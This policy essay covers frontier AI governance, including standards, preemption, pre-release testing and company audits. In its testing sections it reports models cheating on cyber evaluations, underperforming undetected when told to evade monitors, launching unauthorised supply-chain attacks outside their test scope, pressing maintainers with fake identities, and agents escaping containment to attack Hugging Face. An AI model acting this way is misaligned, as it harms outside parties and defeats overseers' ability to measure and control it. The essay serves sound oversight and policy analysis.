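No federal law requires the companies even to disclose their safety standards. The main federal text is the White House Accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed in September. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. The companies promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of these. They also promise to meet regularly to draw up updated safety standards and best practices, which leaves the companies to write future standards.

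It is unclear who drafted the commitment. The Tribune names the signatories but no drafter, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it only as a pact between the chief executives and Trump. The text is written in the companies' voice and repeats "we believe".

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment's flexibility and suggests that the FTC could punish a company for breaking a public promise. A later Cato commentary points out that no threshold marks when a company has failed to keep the commitment, and that it is unclear which agency would judge. The lack of a threshold makes FTC action harder, because a company that promises "robust" controls and then suffers a break-in can reply that robust controls sometimes fail.

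### Outside experts and the European code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, supplies the detail. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they revised the text over several rounds with comments from developers, researchers, civil society groups and governments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

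Through this process, the experts took some decisions away from the companies. The Code names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. GovAI (2026), a research organisation, notes that the Code also commits signatories to describing how they intend their models to behave. But each company still writes its own framework and defines the tiers at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The Code is stricter than SB 53, which also leaves those thresholds to the developer.

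The drafters intended the Code to serve until formal European standards were ready. Technical committees write those standards, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Industry specialists do much of the committees' work, since few others have the time or the expertise. The process is also slow. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for a separate set of standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

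An outside drafter doesn't guarantee a demanding text. In December 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" after about two months of negotiation. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted them. The foundation describes the aim as "a human-centred approach" to AI, but an inspector could not measure a model against that phrase.

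### A public agency

On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that would reverse the approach of SB 53. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check compliance during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). One proposal under consideration in September would instead have had independent third parties write the companies' safety plans. Newsom's advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies the design of legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

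Binding public standards fix the main defect of company frameworks, which is that developers can choose easy limits for themselves. Competitors face the same limits, so a careful company doesn't lose business by respecting them. But the agency may write a bad standard or fail to update a good one, as happened with the federal cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

Khan warns that making the agency more flexible creates another problem, because an agency that keeps revising its standards is continuously open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it", which in this field is a frontier developer. American administrative law offers some protection by generally requiring a federal agency that changes a binding rule to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons for its decision. This slows revision but makes lobbying easier to see. The American electricity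 sector offers a possible compromise, in which industry drafts the standards and a federal agency approves them.

### Why a standard needs a number

Suppose a standard forbids the release of any model that "can" break into a corporate network, and a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts on a practice network. A developer that runs ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes and reporting that the model can't do it. A developer that runs a hundred attempts has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one success. Two honest companies could therefore give opposite answers about the same model. A usable standard has to specify the task, the tools, the number of attempts and the success rate that counts as too high. Without these details, an auditor can confirm only that the company ran some test and was satisfied with the result.

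The computing thresholds in current law don't fill this gap, since they settle only which developers the law covers.

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to evaluate their models for "severe risk", and its provisions on whistleblowers and legal liability depend on the same phrase, but Khan points out that OpenAI never defines it. Under such a law, an employee would not know which concerns were protected, and a court would have to decide after a disaster what the company should have recognised beforehand. Khan expects a similar problem with "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

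The blueprint covers four main areas of risk, and the state of measurement differs among them.

| Risk | What evaluators can observe | What a standard still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model breaks into practice systems, and how often | Agreed test conditions and an unacceptable score |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether a model gives accurate, usable help | An agreed way to turn test answers into real-world danger |
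| Loss of control | Unauthorised actions during tests | Any accepted measure of how likely a model is to escape control |
| Recursive self-improvement | How much of a developer's research AI carries out | Any accepted measure, or a point at which to intervene |

In June 2026, Khan found no agreed method for evaluating any of the four, but she considers evaluation of loss of control and recursive self-improvement the least developed. This is a practical obstacle for California, where Newsom's advisers want the state to have power to cap recursive self-improvement, because a cap requires an agreed measure. If the measure were the share of research that AI does without human direction, one company might count lines of code and another decisions about which experiments to run, and the two could report very different shares for similar work.

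### Measuring with the firms being measured

OpenAI proposes that CAISI, the federal testing body, develop the missing measures later with the developers. Khan objects that the companies would then help design the tests that bind them. A company could benefit without cheating, by sincerely favouring tests that suit its own methods or by arguing that an ability its next model will have is not really dangerous.

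The companies can reply that nobody else knows how to do the measuring, and there is a good deal of truth in this. A serious evaluation needs access to the model, the latest methods for drawing out its abilities, and people who have trained such systems. Khan accepts that the US government currently has none of these. An agency working alone might produce a test that a dangerous model passes because the testers didn't know how to prompt it.

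But Khan also notes that the government could acquire the access and the staff, so joint development would close the gap quickly but isn't necessary. OpenAI itself stresses that the government has intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match. Khan thinks this is a reason for the government to carry out the evaluations. She adds that those assets are hard to use because agencies lack workable arrangements for security clearances and data sharing.

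British experience also weakens the claim that only developers can do the measuring. UK AISI counted unauthorised actions itself in its July tests, although it relied on the developers for access to the models. Its count doesn't settle how many such actions a standard should tolerate, and neither does knowing how to train a model. Companies could propose test methods and explain publicly why they prefer them, while an agency chose the score that triggers a duty. Companies would then no longer decide how much risk other people must accept, though they would keep some influence because the choice of method affects the scores.

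### Federal law and the states

Whichever way legislators choose, they also have to decide whether a federal standard replaces state laws. State officials have opposed replacing them for more than a year. In July 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. When the idea returned in a defence bill that November, Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposing it, including those of Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana and New York, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order discouraging state regulation, but an order to federal agencies cannot by itself repeal a state's law. Wiener told a Washington conference that it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too.

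More detailed federal proposals came out in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The same week, OpenAI published its blueprint, proposing what it called "reverse federalism". California, New York and Illinois would try out rules first, Congress would copy the elements their laws share, and federal law would then override state laws on the same risks. Normally, Congress might instead set a national minimum and let states add to it.

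A single rulebook has advantages. A model released in California is available in Texas the same day, and a developer that files different reports in several states puts effort into paperwork that it could put into safety. OpenAI argues that the state laws already reflect a consensus. Khan is less sure that the available material fits together. The state laws, the European code, the voluntary commitments and CAISI's testing do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them would take substantial drafting.

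Anthropic argues that Congress should not override state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and that even then states should remain free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. It would also let the government block dangerous releases. OpenAI's blueprint would not, so it would not meet Anthropic's condition. The condition is demanding, but it makes one company's proposal the standard for when Congress may override state law, so legislators would need their own reasons for adopting it.

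The most immediate risk is a gap between the end of state law and the start of a working federal system. Congress can displace a state law with one sentence, but CAISI might need years to develop tests, definitions and a supply of qualified auditors. If Congress ended the state duties in 2027 and the federal ones began in 2029, a developer that lost control of its agents in 2028 might not have to tell any government. Khan observes that Congress could avoid part of this gap by copying SB 53's definitions and penalties. No state has a measure of loss of control or recursive self-improvement for Congress to copy.

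The wording of preemption would matter as much as its timing. OpenAI's proposal would displace state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan predicts years of lawsuits over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins. Bonta's case against OpenAI is close to that boundary because it uses a consumer protection law to challenge how the company tests dangerous models. Congress could reduce both problems by naming the state duties it means to replace and keeping each one in force until its federal equivalent is working. Trahan's planned rewrite of the later FRONTIER Act would go further and let stricter state laws remain in force alongside the federal one.

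## Who should test models before release?

Someone has to test whether a model meets a numerical standard. Developers test their own models and let private evaluators and government bodies test some of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all three kinds of testing before its release in September 2026, so it is a useful example.

### How an evaluation works

The tester first needs access to the model, which only the developer can give. A thorough evaluation tests the model both without its safeguards, to learn what it can do and therefore what a thief could do with it, and with them, to learn how much of that an ordinary customer could access. It also helps to see the model's reasoning, which can reveal problems that its actions alone don't show. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, the model frequently asked for permission to carry out an attack, and an automated message told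 it to decide for itself. It sometimes treated that message as approval even when it had reasoned that a person probably hadn't written it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Outside testers usually get limited access, technical information and time. The European Code of Practice calls for them to have "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. A government can also give testers a secure place to work. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the US government can take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

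The testers then choose tasks. In cybersecurity, the simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden data. Harder tasks use a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines where the model must link dozens of steps together. Developers can set some tasks that nobody else could. For example, OpenAI tests its models on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Governments can base tasks on their secret intelligence and weapons knowledge.

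Scoring a test takes judgement. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing a model may use changes its measured ability. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so somebody has to read the transcripts as well as count the successes. A model may also remember the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one from memory and used that. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Developers are well placed to make such corrections because they know what a model trained on.

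A low test score is also becoming harder to trust. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors noticing. The evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted.

Testers report their findings to the developer, and sometimes to the public. OpenAI's system card publicly summarizes a longer internal report on Astra's safeguards. The full report contains details that could help attackers. A government tester may also have findings it can't fully share with the developer. Under Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, officials share the results of classified tests with developers "as appropriate".

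Only the developer can fix the model or its safeguards. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the work as an example of government testing that led to better security. CAISI had early access to the product but did this testing on the released version, so early access alone didn't prevent the flaws from reaching customers.

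Some evidence suggests that safeguards improve under repeated testing. UK AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* from DSIT, the British government department responsible for UK AISI. Every system remained vulnerable to some bypass. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's work and how much the developers would have achieved anyway.

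### The American arrangement

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST described CAISI as the industry's primary contact in government for testing commercial AI systems, but did not promise to publish the results.

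CAISI can't demand a model, issue a subpoena or block a release. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out that a company could discover a dangerous ability in a model, decline to submit it for testing and still legally release it. The companies' main reason to cooperate is that Congress might otherwise make testing compulsory. That threat is weaker when the administration says it prefers light regulation.

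Trump created a second voluntary scheme on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. Developers can ask the NSA's director to decide whether a model still in development is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", according to the Federal Register text. The government helps choose these partners, who get early access so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure. The 30 days may therefore end well before the public can use the model. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

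A draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a lobbying firm. BGR also notes that the signed order added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the organisers must consult. The draft had therefore left out CAISI's department, which has the most experience of testing frontier models for the government. Even in the final version, the Treasury, the NSA and the homeland security department's cyber agency run the scheme and need only consult Commerce. A developer that had just learned that CAISI was its main contact now had to deal with another group of agencies.

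The order's tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the agencies will have to develop the tests.

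Personal connections may matter as much as the formal arrangement. Slaughter and May note that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly Amazon's contact when it raised concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model, even though he did not directly oversee AI testing. If companies approach a tester through whichever official they know best, the tester will find it hard to treat them equally.

### What government testers have found

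UK AISI has published detailed results for several models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The testers also gave it ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of them and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

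The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so an attacker who could afford more tokens might have done better.

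Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. A newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete both ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The six completions are weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. Completing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence. Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners, so the first evaluation no longer described the model they were using.

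UK AISI examined what GPT-6 Astra would do without authorisation by giving it a security test inside a simulated internet and watching for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. With its cyber safeguards off, Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. The main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently than it would on the real internet.

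OpenAI's own summary was more reassuring. The company reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be true because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone. Somebody relying on OpenAI's average would not have expected UK AISI's result, which is a good reason to let an outsider choose some of the tasks.

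On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from a much harder cyber range called Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and the testers planted no route into it. Each model started on a machine connected to the network without login details and had to gain control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

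These tests also ran with the models' safeguards off and no human defenders. UK AISI turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

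Private evaluators and developers can produce results of this kind too. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts got further when they gave the model web access, up to 64 subordinate agents and a well-protected browser to attack. It broke into a version of the browser without some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. The targets were different, so the results don't directly compare the testers, but relying on Irregular's result alone would have meant underestimating what Astra could do.

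### How much can government testers handle?

The Next Web reported in May 2026 that CAISI had fewer than 200 staff, but cited no official figure. UK AISI had more than 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024, but that figure is too old to be a reliable guide to its present size. Current budgets are even harder to establish. UK AISI's Alignment Project has raised £27 million with its partners, but that money funds outside research rather than the institute's own tests.

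A shortage of specialists is probably a bigger constraint on testing than the cost of running the tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a cyber range built by UK AISI, in all 12 attempts. At the median cost, those attempts would have used about $2,000 of computing. But UK AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Testers therefore need enough specialists to build the next test before the current one becomes useless, and those specialists could usually earn more at an AI developer.

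CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left Anthropic, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to run it, and the White House pushed him out after four days. The Next Web reports that it did so because of his connection to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Other researchers at AI companies may now hesitate to join.

Most other governments have even less control over testing. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined places that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers, including the EU. Outside the EU, none imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds, so most could do little about a dangerous model nearing release.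 The working paper counts written provisions, so it doesn't measure how good these bodies are at testing.

Governments can test open-weight models more freely because anyone can download and run them. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. But everyone gets access to the download at the same time, so a government that waits for it can't test the model before release.

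### When the test itself does harm

A tester has to make a model dangerous enough to measure the danger, without letting it hurt anyone. In July 2026, UK AISI and Irregular failed to do this, and so did OpenAI in the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. On 28 July, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm outside the test.

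UK AISI controlled the environment and accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what other uses were allowed. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled safeguards. UK AISI had already explained that such settings were common practice because they reveal a model's full capabilities, but it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

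Irregular meant its tests to run without an internet connection and told the models they had none, but a configuration error left the connection open. The name of a fictional target also happened to match a real website. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. When several companies hire the same specialist, one mistake can affect all of them, and Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

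| Test | Who controlled the environment | What failed | What the tester changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber range | UK AISI | Open internet access; unclear limits; no live monitoring | Internet access only with a specific justification; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable |
| Irregular's capture-the-flag tests | Irregular | Accidental internet access; fictional target shared a real site's name | Paused the tests; added safeguards; began writing guidance on containment |
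| OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI | Agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face | Stricter isolation; monitoring with staff who can stop the work; tests a model must pass before internal use |

Whoever controls the network should be responsible for containment, because nobody else can disconnect it in time. When an outsider runs the test, the developer should still bear some responsibility, because it supplies the model with its safeguards off and may know from its own tests how the model behaves when a task seems impossible. The developer can refuse to hand over the model until the tester has shown that the environment is secure.

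After the incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, and what monitoring and stopping conditions it expects. The developer and the tester should settle these points in writing before a test begins, along with how quickly the tester must report a problem. UK AISI detected its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. That delay might have mattered if the models had a dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's other testers could also trigger.

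The agreement should also say who compensates the victims. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a test that the company ran itself, so it won't determine what a contractor or a government body owes. When a government body runs the test, someone else should investigate any incident. UK AISI planned to have METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review its incident, but the two had not agreed on the scope when UK AISI published its report.

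### Choosing between the testers

Developers can test models earliest, which matters because a model can do harm before it is released. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so a government test in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI now requires its models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, before staff can use them widely inside the company. Only the developer, or an outsider working inside the company, can test at that stage.

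Thirty days should be enough for a government to run tests it has already built. Even the slower of the two successful models, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of only 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy. But thirty days isn't enough to build a new range, and it may be too short for a developer to fix a serious problem and have the government retest the model. If the testers run out of time, what happens next depends on who has the power to delay the release.

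Secrecy is useful when it covers only the tasks in an evaluation. Publishing the model version, the number of attempts and the overall scores lets others judge the result without revealing the tasks. UK AISI publishes much of this information, but often after the model is on sale. It published its supply-chain results for GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the release. It had also tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but its Zero Energy results appeared two weeks after that model went on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Some evaluations may never become public. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the institute had evaluated 22 anonymised models but published only two detailed evaluations.

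None of the outside testers is fully independent. Private evaluators need developers to invite them back, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". The thanks may well be deserved, but a firm in this position has little incentive to be harsh. Government testers don't rely on developers for income, but they do need them for access, and CAISI's director can lose his job for political reasons. A legal right to test would solve the access problem, but it wouldn't protect the director from being fired for political reasons.

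The gap in skill between companies and outside testers is smaller than companies usually suggest. OpenAI's experts were probably better than Irregular at drawing out Astra's abilities, but UK AISI found a pattern of unauthorised attacks that was much less visible in OpenAI's average results. All three made serious mistakes in containing their tests.

Developers should test every model before their own staff use it widely, and should pay for this themselves. Outside testers should then choose their own tasks and repeat some of the developer's tests. Private evaluators can do much of this work, but a government should handle tests that need classified knowledge and should check the private evaluators' results. The government also needs a legal right to access the model in the form it requires, with and without safeguards. Under the present American schemes, a developer with an alarming result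 can avoid a government test by not asking for one.

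## Who should build and run the inspections?

Somebody has to inspect AI companies as well as their models, because testing a model reveals little about the company that built it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the weakness lay both in the model and in how the company ran its experiments. A tester who examines only the finished product won't learn who can copy the model's files, what staff do with unreleased versions, or whether managers described earlier incidents truthfully.

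An inspection regime needs rules on who inspects, how much the inspectors can see, who pays them, who reads their findings, and what happens if the findings are bad. American developers have started to answer these questions for themselves under the White House Accord of September 2026.

### What the companies have promised

The Accord's text begins with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). It sets out four layers of checking: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The board committee matters most for accountability. It receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*,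 2026).

According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the Accord's approach to managing risk is much the same as that of banks and listed companies. But the Accord leaves out most of what makes such a system credible. It doesn't define an independent auditor, require qualifications or test methods, or give the government a role in approving the auditor, so the company chooses its own. The company doesn't have to publish the auditor's report, so the public may have to rely on the company's account of the result. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee should make sure it gets fixed, but no agency supervises the committee and the Accord sets no penalty.

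The original text also had no deadlines. CNA reported that officials and the signatories agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is weaker wording than they accepted for the auditor.

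Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor will presumably apply. The auditor could use that month to suggest better standards, but would then be judging its own advice. The timing is also awkward for the administration, whose Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring. That deadline falls at the start of February, too early for the new auditors to have found much.

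AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the companies gave up nothing, because every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress later writes the four layers into law, it argues, only their smaller competitors will have to build something new. The point about competitors is fair, but the claim that nothing will change is too strong, because the outside evaluations that existed before the Accord mostly concerned models. A large group of researchers who surveyed the field in December 2025 knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. An auditor who really checked a company's internal controls would be new to most of these firms.

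Illinois's SB 315 will go further than the Accord by making annual audits compulsory in 2028. According to Khan, the annual audit in OpenAI's federal blueprint would cover internal controls and governance as well as the safety framework. Under both arrangements, the developer still hires the auditor.

### How deep does an inspection go?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for AI audits so far, includes the same survey of the field. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because an inspector can be right about one part and still misjudge the danger.

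They describe four ways this happens. An auditor may examine a company's best-known product but miss a riskier model, perhaps one built for a single customer or for the company's own researchers. The audited product may change a week later, when an engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat completes the same task in small steps as an agent. And a company may protect its public service well but leave the model itself easy to steal, so a thief can run it without the protections. At least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

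Auditors need to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how people at the company make decisions. The hardware matters because a large unannounced training run would show up in the computing records. Knowing how people make decisions helps auditors judge how far to trust everything else. For example, a safety report deserves less trust if its author had to finish it before a launch date that managers had already announced.

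Some audits can be less thorough than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an auditor could see and therefore how far readers can rely on the conclusion. The cost figures are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they can catch | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; its reasoning; some company documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Anything the company hides; abilities that take skill to draw out |
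| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Carelessness; test results that the company picked because they looked good | Secret training runs; problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion |
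| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing; buildings and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a developer claims that no unreleased model can reach the internet without a manager's approval. At level 1, the auditor reads the policy, interviews the person in charge and mostly believes the answers. At level 2, she picks some past tests, compares them with the approval records and talks to the engineers who ran them. At level 3, she can watch approvals and network traffic as they happen. At level 4, she assumes that somebody may have falsified the records, so several teams arrive without warning and check the hardware independently.

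In June, OpenAI's engineers had seen the first unauthorised traffic in the Hugging Face case but had not understood it. A level 1 audit at that point would probably have reported that the company had a sensible policy. An auditor with continuous access might have asked about the traffic, though she might have misread it too.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be possible by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began at once. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 4 is mainly for cases where even a hostile party must believe the result, such as a treaty between rival states.

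The Accord doesn't specify a level. A signatory could buy a three-week examination of one model, for perhaps half a million dollars, and announce that an independent auditor had checked its controls. The announcement would be true, but most readers would take it to mean much more than it did. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". The public thinks an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise something more modest. An inexpensive remedy would be to require every auditor to state the level and what the audit could not have detected.

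Auditors with deeper access to a model might leak its inner workings. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members may read the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work under similar safeguards, on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors are already allowed to do.

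The full report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor had certified as fair. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has already done something similar for Anthropic. It read the unredacted version of a safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This partly addresses the concern, raised about OpenAI's blueprint, that a developer could redact anything embarrassing.

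However, no level of access can make up for a weak standard. An auditor at level 3 could establish with great confidence that a company had followed its own framework, even if that framework permitted something reckless. Brundage and colleagues admit that existing regulation contains few substantive safety standards to audit against. California's SB 53 is one example.

### Private auditors or government examiners?

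Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, both companies and nonprofits, to do most of the auditing. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as quickly as the technology changes. They also think that leaving audits to private organisations prevents any single institution from gaining too much power over AI. Governments would still set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish those whose audits were negligent or misleading.

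Some of the contributors have an interest in this answer, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and would be obvious candidates for the work. That is a reason to look hard at the claim that governments can't do the job, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The same people also know better than most how little an evaluator can do without good access.

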